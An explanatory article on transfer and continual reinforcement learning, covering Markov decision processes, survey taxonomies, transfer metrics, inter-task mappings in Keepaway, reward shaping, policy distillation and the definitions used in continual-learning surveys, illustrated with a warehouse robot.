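# Transfer and Continual Learning in Reinforcement Learning: Surveys, Distinctions and Catastrophic Forgetting

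## Reinforcement learning, tasks and learning more than one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. Usually an agent learns one task, and a second task requires training another agent from scratch. Transfer learning instead tries to use experience from some tasks to learn, or simply perform, another. Continual learning has the more ambitious goal of a single agent that keeps learning as tasks arrive or change, without losing the abilities it still needs.

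Transfer and continual learning both depend on what counts as a task, which reinforcement learning defines unusually precisely. A warehouse robot can illustrate the definition.

### The decision process

The robot's job is to fetch boxes from shelves and set them on a packing table. At every time step the agent, the robot's control program, receives a state made up of the robot's position, its joint angles and speeds, its battery charge and which box the packers want next. The agent picks an action, such as a set of motor voltages, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is always a single number, such as +1 for each box on the table, with a small deduction for jerky movement. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, uses this deduction to make a pick-and-place arm move smoothly.

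The mathematical object behind this loop is the Markov decision process, a tuple of six parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \rho_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ is $p(s' \mid s,a)$, and the expected reward for taking $a$ in $s$ is $r(s,a)$. The distribution $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) also includes a set of absorbing states, which an agent can enter but never leave. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces $\gamma$ with a fixed number of steps when the work comes in separate episodes, such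 as single shifts.

In a Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters. For example, if an old battery drains faster, a state that lists only the current charge is incomplete. States in practice usually leave something out. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from this case, in which the agent receives only observations and keeps its own internal state. The Markov decision process is then the simpler case in which an observation reveals the environment's whole state.

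The agent's aim is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a box that reaches the table on the tenth step from now counts $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$ times as much as one that reaches it on the next step. With $\gamma = 0$, the robot would have no reason to drive to a shelf, since driving itself earns no reward.

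A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under that rule. Two value functions measure how good a policy is:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The first is the expected return from state $s$ for an agent that follows $\pi$ from there on. The second is the expected return for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. A recursion, the Bellman equation, ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can come next:

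$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_\pi(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state depends on the policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities, so it can change when any of them changes. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state.

### How the agent learns

Nobody hands the agent $p$ or $r$. It has to work from the transitions it experiences, and most methods belong to one of two families or combine them. Q-learning estimates the values of actions:

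$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

After each step, this update moves the estimate for the action just taken a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid S_t, \theta)$$

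This update makes the action just taken more likely in that state, in proportion to the return that followed it.

In a small problem, $Q$ can be a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and an update changes one entry. DQN (deep Q-network), a program that a Google DeepMind team built to play Atari video games, has a much larger input of four stacked frames of 84 by 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A robot with a camera and the same input would hardly ever meet the same state twice, so almost every row of its table would be empty when it was needed. Instead of a table, DQN uses a neural network, a single function with one set of weights that estimates the values of up to 18 actions at once for any input.

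Sharing weights across states lets a deep agent cope with situations it has never met, but it also makes the agent harder to train. Sutton and Barto point out that a function with shared weights normally has far fewer weights than there are states, so changing one weight alters the estimates for many states, and making the estimate for one state more accurate makes others less accurate. Practice with boxes on the top shelf may improve the robot's handling of the bottom shelf or make it worse. This interference can lead to catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. Even within one fixed task, what the robot has to learn changes during training, because each change to the policy changes which states the robot visits and what its actions there are worth.

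### Whose experience the agent learns from

An agent sometimes has to try an action to find out whether it is bad. A common approach is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with some small probability. An on-policy method learns about the policy the agent follows, including its random actions. An off-policy method learns about one policy from experience produced by another, so it can learn the value of the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring.

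The difference can change which route the robot learns. Suppose the shortest route to the packing table runs along the edge of a loading dock, and the robot makes a random move one time in ten. Q-learning is off-policy because its update takes the maximum over next actions. It therefore learns the values of a robot that never moves at random, and so prefers the edge route. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next instead of the maximum. Random moves near the edge sometimes end in a fall, which lowers Sarsa's estimates there, so it learns the longer route. In the textbook version, the robot is a marker on a grid and the dock is a cliff. The policy-gradient update above is also on-policy, since $G_t$ has to come from the policy that $\theta$ currently describes.

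Off-policy methods can learn from a human operator or an older, hand-written controller, provided that the operator or controller at least occasionally took every action the learned policy would take. Sutton and Barto add that off-policy methods tend to be noisier and slower to converge than on-policy methods.

An off-policy agent can also learn from its own past experience, which it stores in a replay buffer. After each step, DQN stores the state, action, reward and next state. It then makes Q-learning updates from a small batch of records drawn at random from the whole buffer. Each experience can therefore be used in many updates, and successive updates no longer come from nearly identical moments. The method has to be off-policy because most of the records come from earlier versions of the policy. A buffer has a finite size and usually overwrites its oldest records first, so some time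 after the robot stops fetching boxes, its buffer no longer contains any records of that task.

### What makes two tasks different

A task, as Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is a stationary Markov decision process with its own distribution of starting states. "Stationary" means that no part of the tuple changes over time. Zhu and colleagues use "task", "domain" and "Markov decision process" as synonyms. Two tasks differ, then, as soon as one component differs, and for the warehouse robot that can happen in several ways:

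- **States.** The company opens a second hall, and the robot can now be in places that did not exist before.
- **Actions.** Mechanics fit stronger motors, which widen the range of forces the arm can apply.
- **Rewards.** The boxes and aisles stay the same, but the manager starts deducting points for energy use.
- **Transitions.** The floor is wet, the boxes are heavier, or the gripper has worn smooth, so the same command has a different effect.
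- **Starting states.** The shift begins at the loading dock and no longer at the charging station.

Zhu and colleagues go through the same five for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that researchers use as a standard test. The worn gripper belongs in the list even though it is a change to the robot, because the agent is only the part that chooses actions. Sutton and Barto usually count motors, joints and sensors as part of the environment, on the principle that anything the agent cannot change at will lies outside it.

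A small difference between tasks can reverse the best decision. Sutton and Barto's example of a can-collecting robot can be adapted to the warehouse. The robot's battery reads either high or low. On a high battery, the robot fetches a box at every step for a reward of 1, and each trip has a 20% chance of leaving the battery low. On a low battery, it can recharge, which earns nothing and restores the high reading, or risk another trip. If the trip succeeds, the robot earns 1 and the battery stays low. If the battery dies on the way, staff rescue the robot, the reward is −3, and the battery is recharged to high. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$.

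If a robot always recharges when its battery is low, the Bellman equation gives a value of 8.47 for a high battery and 7.63 for a low one. The robot could instead make one extra trip on a low battery before recharging. With a new battery that survives 99% of such trips, the extra trip has a value of 7.83, which is more than 7.63, so the robot should go. With an old battery that survives 70%, the value is only 6.89, so it should recharge. The rewards, aisles and boxes are the same in both cases, and only one transition probability differs.

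If the state in this example shows only "low" and not the battery's age, the two tasks require opposite actions in what looks like the same state, and no policy based only on that state can be right for both. The agent needs some sign of which task it is in. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore mention a second way to think about tasks, as a hidden part of the state that the agent must form beliefs about.

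### Five ways to train one robot

If the warehouse handles boxes, crates and bottles, each is a task in the sense just given, because differences in weight and grip change the transitions. The five learning settings differ in what the robot practises, when it practises, and what its owners check.

| Setting | Practice | Order | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Boxes | One task throughout | Boxes |
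| Multi-task | Boxes, crates and bottles, a known set | All three mixed throughout | All three |
| Transfer | Boxes and crates (source tasks), then bottles (target task) | Sources first, target second | Bottles: how fast the robot learns them and how well it ends up handling them |
| Zero-shot generalisation | Boxes and crates only | Any | Bottles, with no further training |
| Continual | Boxes, then crates, then bottles, then whatever follows | One after another, or by gradual change | Each new task and, in most benchmarks, the earlier ones again |

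Readers can easily mistake DQN for an example of the second row, but it belongs in the first. It used the same program, network design and settings for 49 games, but started training on each game from new random weights, so the result was 49 single-task agents.

Transfer differs from zero-shot generalisation in that the robot gets some practice on bottles before the test. Zhu and colleagues treat the zero-shot case as the extreme end of transfer. In both, the owners care about how well the robot handles bottles. A transfer experiment can count as a success even if the robot can no longer lift a box, because nobody tests it on boxes again.

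In continual learning, the agent's performance on the boxes counts again. The agent in a transfer study usually knows when a new task begins, but a continual agent may have to detect the change itself, and the change may be gradual, as when a gripper wears down a little every day. It also cannot foresee the sequence of tasks, and it has to work within limited memory and computing power. Pan and colleagues observe that without that limit, one could store all the data and train a separate model for every task, which would defeat the purpose.

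The literature uses these labels less consistently than the table does. Some authors say "multi-task" when tasks come in sequence, and surveys differ on what counts as continual learning, so a paper's description of its training order is a better guide to its setting than its title. "Lifelong" means the same as "continual" here, although Pan and colleagues find that work called "lifelong" tends to focus on fast adaptation and work called "continual" on avoiding forgetting.

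### Stability and plasticity

A network that has to learn several tasks needs stability, the ability to keep performing earlier tasks while learning new ones, and plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks after training on earlier ones. If the robot's owners freeze its weights once it has mastered boxes, it is perfectly stable but has no plasticity, so it can handle crates only with what it learned from boxes. If they let every weight follow the latest experience, it may learn to pick up crates quickly but forget how to pick up boxes. Researchers call this conflict the stability–plasticity dilemma.

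A robot can lose old skills without losing the ability to learn new ones, and the reverse can also happen. It may learn to handle crates well but become worse at handling boxes, which is forgetting. Or it may still handle boxes well but, after years of training, learn to handle bottles more slowly than a new robot would. This decline in the network's ability to learn new things is called loss of plasticity, and testing the robot on old tasks will not reveal it.

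It is less clear how much stability an agent should have. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a person who learned tennis when young and has not played since. Few people would expect that person to play as well as before, or consider the decline a failure of learning. Similarly, a robot that has become clumsy with bottles has lost nothing its owners want if the warehouse has stopped handling bottles for good, but it has lost a skill they need if the bottles return every December. A test that scores all past tasks equally does not distinguish between these cases.

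## What the surveys of transfer learning classify and measure

Three surveys supply much of the vocabulary for transfer in reinforcement learning, and each defines the subject differently. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, speak of transfer when an agent uses knowledge from source tasks to learn a target task faster than it would have without that knowledge. Lazaric (2012), in *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, treats transfer as an extra phase that comes before ordinary learning and prepares its inputs. Zhu and colleagues, who cover the years in which deep networks took over, define it by its ingredients:

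$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_0,\, a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big], \qquad \pi = \phi(\mathcal{I}_s, \mathcal{I}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_s$ is information from the source tasks and $\mathcal{I}_t$ is information from the target task. The function $\phi$ is any learning procedure that turns the two into a policy, and $\rho_0$ and $Q$ belong to the target task. If $\mathcal{I}_s$ is empty, this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

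The formula does not require the source information to help. Taken literally, Taylor and Stone's 2009 wording would rule out harmful transfer, although they discuss it at length. Their term for it, negative transfer, is still used when an agent does worse on the target task than it would have done from scratch.

### How each survey sorts the methods

Taylor and Stone begin with what an agent would have to do if nobody helped it:

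1. Choose a suitable source task, or several, for the target task it faces.
2. Learn how the source and target tasks are related.
3. Carry the knowledge across effectively.

"Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains: A Survey" (Taylor and Stone, 2009) compares methods on five points: how far the two tasks may differ, who picks the source task, whether the method needs a mapping between the tasks, what kind of knowledge it transfers, and which learning algorithms it works with. No method at the time could reliably choose a source task, work out how it related to the target task, and transfer knowledge between them. In most of the work reviewed, a person chose the source task. The knowledge transferred can be as specific as a table of action values or as general as a rule of play. Taylor and Stone suspect that general knowledge transfers between less similar tasks, though they note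 that nobody had yet shown this. Action values from checkers are unlikely to help in chess, for example, but the idea of a fork, a position that wins whatever the opponent does next, might.

Lazaric goes into less detail on single algorithms and asks what families of them share. His framework has two parts:

$$A_{\text{transfer}}: \mathcal{K}_s^L \times \mathcal{K}_t \to \mathcal{K}_{\text{transfer}}, \qquad A_{\text{learn}}: \mathcal{K}_{\text{transfer}} \times \mathcal{K}_t \to \mathcal{H}$$

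The transfer algorithm takes what the agent collected on $L$ source tasks, plus anything it already has from the target task, and returns knowledge. The learning algorithm combines this knowledge with experience from the target task and returns a solution from $\mathcal{H}$, the set of value functions or policies it can express. The knowledge may be instances (recorded transitions), a representation (such as features) or parameters (such as starting values).

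This explains why different kinds of knowledge improve different things. The error of a learned value function $h$ has two sources:

$$\lVert h - Q^* \rVert \le \varepsilon_1(\mathcal{H}, Q^*) + \varepsilon_2(N)$$

The first term is the error of the best function in $\mathcal{H}$, which no amount of training removes. An example is the error a warehouse robot makes because its input omits the wetness of the floor. The second term shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows. Transferred transitions can reduce the second term, while better features can also reduce the first.

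Zhu and colleagues sort methods by what knowledge is transferred, which reinforcement learning algorithms can use it, how the source and target differ, how much access the agent has to the target, how many interactions with the target it needs, and what the goal is and how it is measured. Several of these criteria overlap with the 2009 list, but access to the target was not on it. Access matters for a robot that trains in simulation, perhaps across many randomised versions of it (domain randomisation), and then gets little time on real hardware.

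Deep networks also widened what counts as a source. Taylor and Stone left imitation and reward shaping out of their survey because they wanted to study agents that reuse their own knowledge. Zhu and colleagues make learning from demonstrations and reward shaping two of their main headings, and their definition allows the source and target to be the same task. Much of what they call transfer is therefore between agents. No known transfer method handled continuous actions, such as motor voltages, in 2009, but such methods were common a decade later.

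### Five measures of the benefit

Taylor and Stone give five measures of transfer, each with a weakness. The measures compare two learning curves on the target task, one for an agent with transfer and one for an agent that starts from scratch. A learning curve plots reward per episode against experience.

| Measure | What it compares | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | Performance at the very start of the target task | Ignores all the learning that follows |
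| Asymptotic performance | The level each agent finally reaches | It is hard to tell when learning has finished |
| Total reward | The areas under the two curves | Depends on when the experiment stops |
| Transfer ratio | The gain in area, relative to the area without transfer | Depends on where the reward scale has its zero |
| Time to threshold | The experience each agent needs to reach a chosen level | The level is arbitrary |

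The transfer ratio looks like the natural choice for comparing results across tasks, and it is the least safe of the five. With $A$ for the area under a curve, it is

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{transfer}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

If the area under the learning curve is 1000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. Suppose both agents also receive 1 extra reward at the end of every episode, and each curve covers 1000 episodes. The areas become 2000 and 1500, and the ratio drops to 0.33, although neither agent has played any better or worse. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. Negative rewards can make the ratio negative even when transfer helps. In mountain car, a standard test problem, the agent loses 1 at every step until it gets an underpowered car up a hill. If the areas are −500 with transfer and −1000 without, transfer has halved the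 total penalty, but the ratio is −0.5.

The definition of the transfer ratio also varies. Taylor and Stone's *An Introduction to Inter-task Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* divides one area by the other, which turns the 1.0 above into 2.0. Zhu and colleagues use the term for the ratio of the two final performances. A reported transfer ratio of 1 can therefore mean that transfer doubled the total reward or left it unchanged.

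Even the sounder measures can give conflicting results for the same agent. Lazaric describes a target task with two goals in different places, one worth slightly more than the other. An agent that starts with a policy for the lesser goal does well at once, so its jumpstart is large. But it then gathers experience away from the better goal, and may take longer to find it than an agent learning from scratch. A transferred policy can also score badly at first and still help the agent explore.

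Researchers must also choose whether to count the time spent on the source task. Someone who designs an easy task as a stepping stone to a hard one should count it, because training on the easy task may take more time than it saves. The time can be ignored if the agent learned the source task long ago for its own sake. Taylor and Stone observe that most methods assume a person arranges the tasks, yet don't count the source time. Their overview marks only five papers as counting it. In one of these, from 1985, an agent learned to balance a long, light pole on a cart before a short, heavy one, and the whole sequence took less time than learning to balance the short, heavy pole alone.

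Zhu and colleagues assume that source knowledge is usually easy to obtain and that access to the target may not be. This is reasonable when the source is a simulator and the target is a car on a road. A single total of training time can then mislead, because an hour in the car is much harder to obtain than an hour in the simulator, so it is safest to report the two times separately.

### Mapping one task onto another

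An agent cannot directly reuse a policy if the target task has different states or actions. The best-studied example in these surveys is Keepaway, a simulated robot soccer task. A team of keepers tries to hold the ball inside a square while takers try to win it, and the keepers earn a reward of 1 for every time step the ball stays in play. With three keepers and two takers, the keeper with the ball observes 13 numbers, mostly distances between players, and chooses between holding the ball and two passes. With four keepers and three takers, it observes 19 numbers and has a third pass to choose from. The takers' play also changes, because two takers must both chase the ball, while a third is free to intercept passes.

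An inter-task mapping links the two versions. One part, $\chi_X$, pairs each state variable of the larger game with one from the smaller game, and the other, $\chi_A$, does this for actions. "Hold" corresponds to "hold", and the passes to the closest and second-closest teammates correspond to themselves. The new pass, to the third-closest teammate, has no counterpart, so the designers pair it with the pass to the second-closest. The agent then starts the larger game with the estimates

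$$Q_{\text{target}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{source}}\big(\chi_X(s), \chi_A(a)\big)$$

and goes on learning from there. These estimates are wrong for the new game, and they give little or no jumpstart. They still speed up what follows. In the experiments that Taylor and Stone report in their introduction, keepers who started from scratch needed just over 30 simulator hours to reach an average of 11.5 seconds of possession. Keepers who had first played 6,000 episodes of the smaller game needed just under 9. The smaller game had taken just over 20 hours, though, so the total hardly moved. A much shorter apprenticeship of 250 episodes did reduce the total.

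*Transfer Learning for Policy Search Methods* (2006) applies the same mapping to policies. The keepers' policies here are small neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm improves from generation to generation. For each network from the smaller game, the procedure is:

1. Create a new network with 19 inputs for the state (plus a constant one), 4 outputs and as many hidden nodes as the old one had.
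2. For every pair of nodes in the new network, look up the corresponding pair in the old one.
3. If the old pair has a link, add a link with the same weight to the new pair.

The outputs for the second and third pass start with the same incoming weights, and evolution has to pull them apart. The results, in simulator hours, are averages over ten runs:

| Possession to reach (seconds) | From scratch | 5 source generations: target only | 5 source generations: total | 10 source generations: target only | 10 source generations: total |
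|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 87.3 | 30.2 | 96.3 | 50.1 | 199.3 |
| 7.5 | 152.1 | 40.2 | 106.4 | 80.9 | 230.2 |
| 8.0 | 286.7 | 64.8 | 130.9 | 116.7 | 250.9 |
| 8.5 | 416.6 | 124.3 | 183.0 | 168.4 | 302.6 |
| 9.0 | 474.4 | 229.0 | 281.2 | 229.5 | 363.8 |

Transfer reduces training time on the target task at every threshold. When training on the source task is included, the result depends on the threshold. With ten source generations, transfer more than doubles the total time needed to reach 7 seconds but saves about 110 hours in reaching 9. With five, it is slightly slower at 7 seconds, though the difference is not statistically significant, and clearly faster at higher thresholds. An experimenter could honestly report these results as a success or a failure, depending on which column and threshold they chose. The savings at the highest thresholds are probably understated, since runs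 that had not reached the threshold after 500 hours were counted as taking 500.

More skill on the source task does not always give a better starting point. In *Transfer Learning for Policy Search Methods*, ten generations of training on the smaller game helped less than five. The paper suggests overfitting to that game as one reason, and earlier Keepaway work had found something similar.

Both experiments relied on a hand-written mapping, and a wrong mapping harms learning. Actions with the same name can even have opposite effects. If the mountain car faces the other way, "forward" takes it down the hill it used to climb. Some methods search for the mapping instead. MASTER, a 2008 algorithm, stores many source transitions and builds a rough model of the target task from a few target transitions. It then tries every possible pairing of variables and actions, and keeps the one under which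 the model best predicts the stored data. This needs little experience in the target task but a lot of computing, because the number of pairings grows quickly with the number of variables and actions. In more recent work that Zhu and colleagues describe, two different robots first learn the same task. A network then uses what they learned to find features in which their states correspond.

Transfer can hurt performance even with a correct mapping between tasks if their goals conflict. In Giveaway, three agents try to lose the ball as fast as they can. The variables match those of Keepaway, but what an agent learns in Giveaway makes it worse at Keepaway. Taylor and Stone expect value transfer to work if the best source action maps to the best target action, or if the transferred values are about the right size.

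### Reward shaping

A warehouse robot that gets a reward only when a box reaches the table may wander for hours before it gets one. An engineer could add a bonus for each step towards the table. But if there is no penalty for steps away, the robot can collect more reward by moving back and forth than by delivering boxes.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the way round this in 1999. They give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and add to each reward

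$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A step towards a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and a step back forfeits it. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only the potential of the first state survives. The agent has no influence over that state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. In terms of action values, $Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Every action in a state shifts by the same number, and the best one stays the best. If episodes end, the potential of the final state has to be zero, or the sum would depend on where the episode stopped. Zhu and colleagues add that the condition is also necessary: without further assumptions about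 the task, no other form of bonus carries this guarantee.

The guarantee covers the best policy, not how long the agent takes to find it. A potential that rises towards the wrong shelf will send the robot there until enough real rewards correct it. This negative transfer slows learning, but it is temporary with enough exploration.

Shaping becomes transfer when the potential comes from another task. Taylor and Stone generally exclude shaping, but they include Konidaris and Barto's method, in which an agent learns a shaping reward from its own sensors. The agent may learn, for example, that getting closer to a beacon tends to lead to reward, and it reuses this in new tasks with different maps. The learned shaping reward helps only where beacons still mark rewards, and working out whether they do was an open problem. Zhu and colleagues find that most later work has developed new forms of the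 bonus, and little has addressed where a good potential should come from.

### Demonstrations and teachers

An agent can also start from recorded behaviour, such as that of a human operator or an older policy. Pure imitation tries to reproduce this behaviour, while learning from demonstrations also gives the agent rewards, so it can outperform the demonstrator. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, for example, extends DQN with a second replay buffer that permanently stores the demonstrations. Throughout training, the agent samples from both this buffer and the one holding its own experience.

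Bad demonstrations are the obvious risk. Nair and colleagues (2018) handle it with a filter on the training loss:

$$L = \sum_i \big\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i \big\rVert^2 \; \mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi_\theta(s_i))\,\big]$$

The loss pulls the policy towards the demonstrated action $a_i$ only where the agent's value estimate is higher for $a_i$ than for the policy's action. This filter depends on the accuracy of the value estimate, which is poor early in training. Other methods gradually reduce the influence of the demonstrations.

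Good demonstrations also leave out some states. An expert operator who never drops a box provides no example of picking one up from the floor. A robot that drops one is then in a state the demonstrations do not cover, and if rewards are rare, it has little else to guide it. Zhu and colleagues call this covariate drift.

Policy distillation uses a trained network as the teacher. Because the teacher can answer for any state, the student gets its full preferences over all the actions, where a demonstration shows only the one chosen. In the version by Rusu and colleagues (2015), separate teachers first learn separate tasks and record their action values $q(s,a)$ for many states. A softmax turns these into probabilities:

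$$p_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The student's policy $\pi_\theta$ then minimises the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to its own, summed over the recorded states:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_s \sum_a p_\tau(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{p_\tau(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

The formula as Zhu and colleagues print it omits the temperature $\tau$ inside the logarithm, so it is not a KL divergence. The temperature controls how evenly the teacher's probabilities, which the student learns to match, are spread across the actions. If a teacher values three actions at 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. At 0.1 they are 0.73, 0.27 and nearly zero. A low temperature suits action values, which often differ by little even when the choice matters.

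One student can learn the tasks of several teachers this way, usually with a smaller network than theirs. Either the teacher or the student can act in the environment to generate the training states. If the teacher acts, the student sees only situations that arise from competent play. If the student acts, it also learns what the teacher would do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. Zhu and colleagues report that more recent work favours letting the student act, which explores better in experiments, especially when the teacher always picks the same action in a given state.

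Distillation passes on the teacher's errors as well as its skill, and a teacher trained on a different task may assign high probability to wrong actions. Schmitt and colleagues (2018) therefore reduce the weight of the distillation term during training until the student learns from rewards alone. The teacher can still slow learning, but it does not permanently limit the student. Most of these methods also assume that expert teachers are always available. The survey leaves open how to learn from a poor teacher or from one the student can query only a limited number of times.

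### Reused representations

A trained network also contains features, its internal description of the input, and a new task may need many of the same ones. According to Zhu and colleagues, this family of methods assumes that the two tasks share some part of their states, actions or rewards, and that the network can separate the shared part from the rest.

Devin and colleagues (2017) build the separation into the network for the case of several robots and several jobs:

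$$\pi(s) = f_r\big(g_k(s_{\text{env}}),\, s_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

Each job $k$ has a module $g_k$ that processes information about the surroundings, and each robot $r$ has a module $f_r$ that combines the output of $g_k$ with the state of the robot's own body. If a warehouse has trained one arm on crates and another on bottles, it can connect the crate module to the second arm's module, even though the two have never trained together. Among other designs, successor features separate what tends to happen from the reward it brings, which suits tasks that differ only in their rewards, and progressive networks freeze the old network and connect a new one to it.

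Older methods did something similar without deep networks. Lazaric gives the example of two rooms joined by a door. An agent has to go through the door to reach any goal in the far room, so a ready-made routine for reaching the door helps with every such task. A useless routine does no permanent harm, because the agent keeps all its basic actions and can still learn any policy.

Some kinds of reuse limit what the agent can learn. Sherstov and Stone (2005) generate variations of a source task and keep only the actions that are the best choice at some point in at least one of them. The agent learns faster because it has fewer actions to try, but it can never find the best policy if the target task needs an action that was removed. Frozen features carry the same risk when they discard a detail that matters only in the target task. Bad starting values and bad advice are less limiting. Torrey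 and colleagues (2006) deliberately gave an agent bad advice and found that the agent unlearned it over time.

### Why negative transfer is hard to predict

It would help to know in advance whether two tasks are similar enough for transfer, but Taylor and Stone use an example to show why the obvious tests fail. An agent starts at one end of a hallway and walks east to a junction, where it can go north to room B or south to room C. It stays in the room it enters. In the source task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every further step in B and no reward otherwise. In the target task, C is the rewarded room instead. The best policies for the two tasks differ only at the junction. Yet an agent that reuses its old policy receives no reward, and one that starts with its old action values keeps going north until learning has lowered its estimate for B.

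A mathematical bound exists for this situation. Lazaric presents a result by Phillips (2006), which defines a distance $d^*(s)$ between the two tasks at each state from their differences in reward and transitions. If the agent uses the best source policy $\pi_s$ on the target task, its loss there satisfies

$$\big\lVert V_t^{\pi_s} - V_t^{*} \big\rVert \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\, \max_s d^*(s)$$

In the hallway, the rewards in B differ by 1, so the largest distance is at least 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is at least 20. This is correct but useless here, because no policy in the target task can earn a return above 10. The true loss is 9 at the junction and less further back. Taylor and Stone add that computing the bound may take more work than learning the target task directly.

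Other methods measure similarity using data from the target task. Lazaric and colleagues (2008) collect a few target transitions and calculate how probable each would have been in each source task. They then reuse more transitions from the source tasks where those probabilities are higher. In their experiments, this method identified the relevant sources and avoided negative transfer. The hallway would be a hard case because every transition before the rooms is equally probable in both tasks, and a small sample might contain only those transitions.

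Fernández and Veloso (2006) have the agent choose among its old policies by trying them. At the start of each episode it picks policy $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{tW_i}$, where $W_i$ is the average return that policy has earned on the target task so far. The same rule applies to the policy it is now learning. The factor $t$ grows over time, so the agent settles on the policy that works best and soon stops picking harmful ones. Trying each policy uses up experience, and the amount needed rises with the number of old policies.

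All five metrics measure performance only on the target task, so they cannot detect forgetting. Taylor and Stone set lifelong learning aside as a more demanding problem, and Lazaric lists it among the open questions.

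## What the surveys of continual reinforcement learning classify and measure

When agents are also judged on earlier tasks, researchers have to specify what can change from one task to the next, which abilities the agent should keep, and how to score it. Three surveys cover these questions. Khetarpal and colleagues (2022) define the problem in its most general form. Pan and colleagues (2025, since revised) look more closely at how researchers set up experiments and what their agents store. In *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Zuffer, Burke and Harandi (2025) write for newcomers, state that they do not offer a taxonomy, and include a chapter on robots.

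### What changes, and what causes the change

Khetarpal and colleagues arrive at the continual problem by letting every part of a decision process depend on the time $t$:

$$M_t = \langle \mathcal{S}_t, \mathcal{A}_t, p_t, r_t, \mathcal{O}_t, x_t \rangle$$

The last two parts are new here. $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations, and the function $x$ turns the true state into what the agent observes. If the warehouse robot's camera lens gets scratched, $x$ changes even though the shelves and boxes haven't moved.

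In this generality the problem is hopeless. If the rules could change in any way at every step, past experience would be no guide to the next one. Researchers therefore assume some regularity. One common assumption limits the speed of change:

$$|f(i,t) - f(i,t')| \le C\,|t - t'|$$

Here $f$ is any of the parts above, $i$ is its input and $C$ is a constant. If $f$ is the probability that a gripper that is wearing out drops a box, and $C$ is 0.001 per day, the probability a month from now is within 0.03 of today's. Another common assumption is that everything stays fixed for a while and then jumps, as when the warehouse switches from boxes to crates. Experiments with a numbered list of tasks have this piecewise form. Some theorists instead limit the total amount of change but not when it happens.

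Khetarpal and colleagues then describe a continual problem by its scope, which is the list of parts that change, and its driver, which is the cause of the change. Most work changes the rewards, the transitions or both. By 2022, few researchers had studied changing actions or observations, and Khetarpal and colleagues knew of no method that allowed everything to change at once. The driver can take four values. In the table, $z$ is the current task and $z'$ is the next one.

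| Driver | What the next task depends on | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Nothing but fixed odds, $p(z)$ | Each morning brings boxes, crates or bottles at random, with the same odds every day |
| Passive | The current task, $p(z' \mid z)$ | Crates follow boxes, and bottles follow crates, whatever the robot does |
| Active | Also the agent's state and action, $p(z' \mid s,a,z)$ | The gripper wears out faster the harder the robot squeezes |
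| Hybrid | The agent's behaviour and outside causes | The gripper wears with use and also rusts in damp weather |

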